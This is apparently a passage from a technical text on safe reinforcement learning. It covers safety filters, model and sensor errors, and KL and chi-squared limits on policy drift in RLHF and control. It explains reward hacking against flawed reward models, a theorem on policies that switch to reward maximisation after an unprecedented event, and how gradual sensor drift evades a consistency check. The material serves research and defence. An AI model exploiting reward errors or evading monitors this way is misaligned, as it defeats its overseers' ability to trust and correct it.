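| TD3 with learned network | 2,653 | 0.67 | 8 of 8 |
| TD3 with learned formula | 2,650 | 0.67 | 7 of 8 |

With only eight cavities, TD3 did at least as well without the predictor, so the predictor helped only when there were too many settings to explore by trial and error. The formula also predicted energy more accurately than the network for settings far from the agent's usual choices. This mattered when Colen and colleagues trained a single policy that operators could adjust to favour either less heat or fewer trips. Only the version with the formula still reliably stayed within the energy band across the full section.

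The formula can help only after the agent has learned it. Rewards fell at first because the early formula was wrong, and on the adjustable task the formula's energy estimate began to settle only after 50,000 steps. An earlier agent that could use an accurate simulator from the start learned faster and found settings with less heat, so engineers who already know the formula should supply it.

### Filtering during training or only afterwards

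Developers can train a policy freely and attach a safety filter when they deploy it. This works with any policy, including one trained by somebody else, and it keeps the filter's computing time out of training. But the policy was trained on a machine that carried out its proposed actions unchanged. If it learned to approach the wall at 10 metres per second and swerve at the last moment, the filter would brake first and leave the car slow and close to the wall, in a state that training may never have included. This happened to the simulated robot described earlier, which got stuck near an obstacle when Zhao and colleagues added a repair layer only after training.

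If the filter is present from the start of training, the policy can learn to plan around it, and the machine is protected while the policy is still bad. In Donti and colleagues' tests, unprotected policies soon became unstable under worst-case disturbances, while those with a projection layer stayed stable throughout training. The tests don't show how much performance comes from training with the layer instead of adding it later, because the unprotected policies never received the layer.

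If a safety filter always brakes in time during training, a policy that accelerates towards every wall may earn as much reward as a careful one. That policy becomes dangerous if someone removes the filter or uses the policy in a car without one. Penalising the distance between the proposed and filtered actions reduces this problem, as it does for other projection layers. Developers also need to record which action the machine carried out, because a critic that links the result of braking to a proposal to accelerate will learn that accelerating near walls is safe.

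POLICEd RL enforces its safety condition entirely through training, with no filter afterwards. Bouvier and colleagues found that this condition often conflicted with the task and made training unstable. On the pendulum, they alternated between ordinary training and training only at the buffer's corners.

### When the model is wrong

A filter's guarantee applies to the engineers' model of the machine, which may differ from the real machine. On a wet road, the car's brakes might deliver 3 metres per second squared instead of 4. The filter still permits a speed of 10 metres per second at 12.5 metres from the wall if the car then brakes fully, but with the weaker brakes the car hits the wall at 5 metres per second. Calculating h with b = 3 would prevent the collision, but would also make the car slow down earlier on dry roads.

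The same applies to Donti and colleagues' bound on disturbances. In the example with one state variable, the layer accepts u = −2 at x = 1. If the real disturbance is 2, above the permitted maximum of 0.5, x grows at a rate of 1, and the projection layer can't detect that the bound has been exceeded.

Much of the evidence comes from simulators, which include problems such as worn brakes or delayed signals only if someone programs them in. Donti and colleagues, Bouvier and colleagues, and Colen and colleagues all report simulated results. Cao and colleagues thank a colleague for helping to put Phy-DRL on a physical four-legged robot. POLICEd RL would be awkward to move to hardware because estimating ε means trying random actions inside the buffer, and training on the pendulum repeatedly placed it at the buffer's corners. Both are harmless in a simulator, but on a real arm they would mean experimenting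 right next to the region that the arm must not enter.

### When the sensors are wrong

A filter checks the state that the sensors report. Suppose the car is 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, but its sensor reads 17.5 metres. The filter calculates h = 5 and requires braking at only 2 metres per second squared. The car needs its full 4 metres per second squared to stop before the wall, so braking any less makes a collision unavoidable, even though every check up to that point has passed.

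A false reading can even make a filter override a good action. In the example with one state variable, suppose the true state is x = 1 but the reported state is −1. The projection layer then requires u ≥ 2, so if the network proposed the correct action, u = −3, the layer would replace it with one that pushes the real system further from its target.

Engineers can allow for ordinary sensor errors by adding a margin. If the distance reading is never wrong by more than half a metre, subtracting half a metre from it restores the guarantee, as long as the speed reading and the model are right. An attacker who can alter the readings can exceed that limit. Comparing each reading with the model's prediction catches sudden changes, but an attacker can avoid detection by changing the readings gradually. A check that allows differences of 0.1 metres will accept a reading that drifts by 0.05 metres each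 time, and after 100 readings the error is 5 metres. A second, independent sensor is a better defence, because the attacker would have to falsify both consistently.

The worst-case disturbances in Donti and colleagues' experiments don't test this kind of attack, because they act on the system itself, within the stated bounds, while the policy still receives the true state. Physical knowledge in the policy's model offers only limited protection. Drgoňa and colleagues note that learned motion predictors are often vulnerable to noise and deliberate manipulation. Equations of motion guarantee that another vehicle could drive the path predicted for it, but if its recorded positions are false, it may not be on that path.

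## Keeping a learned policy close to a reference policy

A policy learned by trial and error often starts from one that people already trust to some degree, such as a language model trained to imitate human writing. Developers can limit how far training moves the policy from this starting point, which then serves as the reference policy. If both policies output a single action, developers can compare the actions directly, as they do when a network imitates an MPC controller. Many policies instead output a probability for every possible action and choose one at random according to those probabilities. Even an exact copy of such a policy can choose a different action, so developers need to measure the distance between the probabilities rather than compare single actions.

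### Two measures of distance

Suppose a car is approaching a junction. The reference policy brakes with probability 0.9 and coasts with probability 0.1, while the learned policy brakes with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.2.

Total variation is the largest difference between two policies' probabilities for the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability, which is ½·(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 here.

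The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a learned policy π from a reference π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a. In the example, this is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The order matters, since swapping the two policies gives 0.037.

The two measures differ most for actions that the reference never takes. If the reference never coasts, any chance that the learned policy coasts makes the KL divergence infinite, but a total variation limit of 0.1 still allows it to coast one time in ten.

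### How small differences add up

If the total variation is at most δ at each step, it can reach T·δ over T steps. With δ = 0.01, this bound reaches 1 after 100 steps and then guarantees nothing, because total variation can never exceed 1.

The exact result depends on whether the limit applies in every state or only on average over the states visited. Developers can enforce a limit of δ in every state by taking the action from the reference with probability 1 − δ and from the network otherwise. With δ = 0.01, 63 percent of 100-step runs include at least one action from the network, so the total variation over the run is at most 0.63. If the same limit applies only on average, the policy can restrict its deviations to runs where it has not yet deviated, and it can then depart from the reference in every run.

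*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the fact that the KL divergence between the two policies over a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the learned policy's runs. An average of 0.005 nats per step therefore adds up to 0.5 nats over 100 steps.

### What a KL limit says about a rare event

Suppose the reference causes an accident with probability q in a whole run, and the learned policy causes one with probability p. If the total KL divergence is at most D, then

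p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D.

For an accident that the reference causes once in a million runs, this allows:

| Total KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible accident probability |
|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

A limit of 0.5 nats lets the accident become about 50,000 times as likely, because the divergence needed to raise an event to a given probability grows only with the logarithm of its rarity under the reference. If the reference caused the accident once in a billion runs, the same limit would still let the learned policy cause it in 3.1 percent of runs. These are the worst cases the limit permits, and training pushes the policy toward them only if the accident, or whatever leads to it, earns more reward.

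### The KL term in language-model training

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual training objective as

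average reward − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is often the model before this stage of training. The KL term is a soft constraint, and β sets its price. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000.

The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The reward model is most reliable on text like the responses it learned from. Without the penalty, training can settle on a narrow set of responses that score highly only because the reward model overrates them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains.

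Many reasoning models train on problems whose answers a program can check, which removes the need for a learned reward model. Developers of these models disagree about whether to use a KL penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several training recipes that omit it, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and MiMo, and two that keep it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, while other subjects benefit from different strengths. Among papers from 2026, *Sparsity Curse* describes the penalty as common, *DeepTool* sets its coefficient to zero, and *Euston* sets it to 0.001.

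The coefficient β alone is a poor guide to how far a policy will move. *Euston* describes 0.001 as low enough to leave the policy substantial freedom. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the same value pulled a partly trained model back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero. According to the survey, the model's scores on a mathematics competition then stopped improving much, and the developers dropped the term. The two projects used different models, data and training code, so it is safer to measure the divergence than to infer it from β.

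Developers also use KL terms to keep training stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 made errors grow during training when rewards were rare. That penalty kept the policy near the version that had generated the latest training data, rather than near a fixed, trusted reference.

A policy can produce text that is likely under the reference model without staying close to that model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for responses with a high average likelihood per token under the reference model. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens as the responses became repetitive. Unlike a KL term, the bonus did not penalise the policy for concentrating on a few predictable continuations.

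### When the reference is an imitation

A language model's reference is a learned imitation of people, and a policy can be close to the imitation but far from the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can happen even when the policy and the people both have a small KL divergence from the imitation. Suppose people never press a certain button, but a good imitation of them presses it once in 1,000 opportunities. The people's divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the people.

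Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some programs imitate people until an event that has never happened before, then switch to maximising reward.
2. Until that event, such a program makes the same predictions as one that never switches, so the data cannot count against it.
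3. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the switch adds 20 bits, the program keeps about a millionth of the weight of the original.
4. A policy can therefore behave like the switching program after the event for a total of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

Twenty bits is only an illustration, and describing a real reward and a real event could take many more. But the number of bits does not grow with the length of the run. More training data helps only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer can run exactly, and it shows only that a high-reward policy with a small divergence exists. The danger depends on whether the agent finds that policy and whether the reward is flawed enough that near-maximal reward means bad behaviour.

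Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher, and an unmodified copy played the student. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an empty reply. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune because it either prevented learning or became negligible once the teacher found a rewarding strategy. They therefore built the policy so that its total divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

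With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The first few empty messages used much of the budget. After that, the reference policy predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of it. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model that served as the judge, preferred the original model's conversations in 84.7 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 88.7 percent with the 20-nat policy.

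The experiment supports the idea that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour and incur the penalty for diverging from the reference policy only once. It included only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the policy had learned too little. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the theorem's link between high reward and simplicity, since silence would be simple regardless of its reward.

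A proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. If one model gives braking 0.9 and coasting 0.1, and another gives braking 0.6 and coasting 0.4, the imitator uses 0.6 for braking and 0.1 for coasting. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within that limit of the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful version for a large language model.

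### Rewards with extreme errors

Some problems would remain even with a perfect reference. Kwa and colleagues model the measured reward as a response's true value plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose the reference policy produces, once in a billion attempts, a response whose measured reward is 1,000 too high. A learned policy that gives this response 1 percent of the time raises its average measured reward by 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference. If the reference produces a response whose reward is 1 million too high with probability 10⁻¹⁸, the learned policy can gain the same 10 points by giving that response once in 100,000 attempts, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed,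 some policies achieve arbitrarily high measured reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while their true value stays near the reference's.

This does not happen when the error has light tails. If the chance of an error of size t were e^(−t), either of these gains would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the error is also independent of the true value and the true value has no upper limit.

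Two open reward models were tested on random text, and one of them was also tested on responses from a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for responses with unusually high rewards found none worth exploiting. A policy that gave the best of these responses 1 percent of the time would have diverged from the reference policy by 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

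These tests make the extreme failure look unlikely for the models tested, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. The independence assumption also seems to fail in practice. Kwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which true quality fell as the policy moved further from its reference, and they suspect that large errors tend to occur in bad responses. A reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but not other errors in the reward.

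### Limiting the states that a policy visits

A policy can stay close to its reference at every step and still reach very different states. If it gives a patient slightly less insulin each time, blood glucose can gradually leave the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares how often two policies reach each state-action pair. It also replaces KL with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, the average of π/π₀ − 1 over the learned policy's choices. This penalises a policy much more heavily for making rare events more likely. For the one-in-a-million accident, a limit of 0.5 allows a probability of 0.07 percent under χ² and 5.1 percent under KL.

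Their theorem covers a measured reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. With each gain in standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

If r = 0.8, χ² = 0.25 and the measured reward rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. This bound holds only if the policy never visits a state–action pair that the reference never visits. Developers have to estimate r even though they can't measure the true reward everywhere, and an estimate that is too high makes the bound too optimistic.

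Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on simulated traffic, lockdown policy during a pandemic, insulin dosing and a small grid on which a robot waters tomatoes. Each reward had a known flaw. For example, the insulin reward put too much weight on saving money. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Task | Reference | No limit | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
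|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Limiting the actions alone prevented the disasters but brought almost no improvement on the pandemic and insulin tasks. Limiting states and actions together worked better on all four tasks. The table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which developers could not identify without knowing the true reward. Limiting both is also harder, because a separate network has to estimate how much the visited states differ from those the reference policy visits.

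For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of limit are equivalent. In RLHF, policies limited by χ² divergence scored 16.94 and those limited by KL divergence scored 16.81. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a limit gave a score of 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### Staying near familiar states

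Sometimes the only reference is a collection of recorded states and actions. A controller that relies on a learned model should stay near these records, because the model may be wrong elsewhere. The controller can estimate the density P(s, a), a measure of how common each state–action pair is in the data, and forbid actions whose density is below a cutoff c. This checks only the current step, so it can allow a common action that leads to a state where every available action is rare. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) gives the example of a drone that flies straight because its next position is clear, but is then too close to a tree to turn.

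Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, solve this by scoring an action by the lowest density that the system will have to pass through if it chooses its later actions as well as possible. The calculation starts with G(s, a) = −ln P(s, a) and repeats

G(s, a) ← max(−ln P(s, a), smallest G available in the next state).

A high G means the system will eventually have to enter unfamiliar states. Suppose a drone's actions must have a density of at least 0.05. Flying straight has a density of 0.2 but leads only to actions with a density of 0.001, while turning has a density of 0.1 and lets the drone keep taking actions at that density. A limit on the current action's density allows both. The corrected score treats flying straight as having a density of 0.001 and rules it out.

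If G is at most −ln c, some next action keeps G at or below that value, so the system can stay above the cutoff forever. This guarantee assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that G is correct. Kang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a G learned from data with limited errors. They also note that a model can be inaccurate even in a familiar state.

The method limited a model predictive controller on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and simulated insulin dosing. On all three, the controller earned more reward with this method than with a plain density limit, a limit based on disagreement between several models, or no limit. The cutoff needed tuning because the hopping robot fell over when the cutoff was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

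### Average and worst-case limits

A KL limit averages over actions and runs, so it can permit a large change in a rare situation if the policy stays close to the reference elsewhere. A worst-case limit applies to every output. For probabilities, it can require that no action in any state be more than k times as likely as under the reference. Over T steps, no event can then become more than kᵀ times as likely as under the reference.

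With k = 1.01 and 100 steps, the probability of the one-in-a-million accident can rise to at most 2.7 in a million. This cap also keeps the total KL divergence below 1 nat, but a KL limit of 1 nat alone would allow the accident in 9.5 percent of runs. The cap is less flexible than a KL limit. If the reference takes a good action 1 percent of the time, the capped policy can take it at most 1.01 percent of the time, whereas a KL limit lets the policy make large changes where they increase reward the most. Either limit can also preserve the reference's mistakes, as a band around a reference function can.

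The worst-case rule is easier to interpret than an average KL limit. A person can check it in any one state by comparing two lists of probabilities, and one violation is enough to show that the policy breaks the rule. Checking the average limit takes many runs. A KL limit is easier to understand when converted into the largest probability it allows for a named event. An operator who would accept "0.5 nats" without question might well object to "an accident in up to 5 percent of runs".
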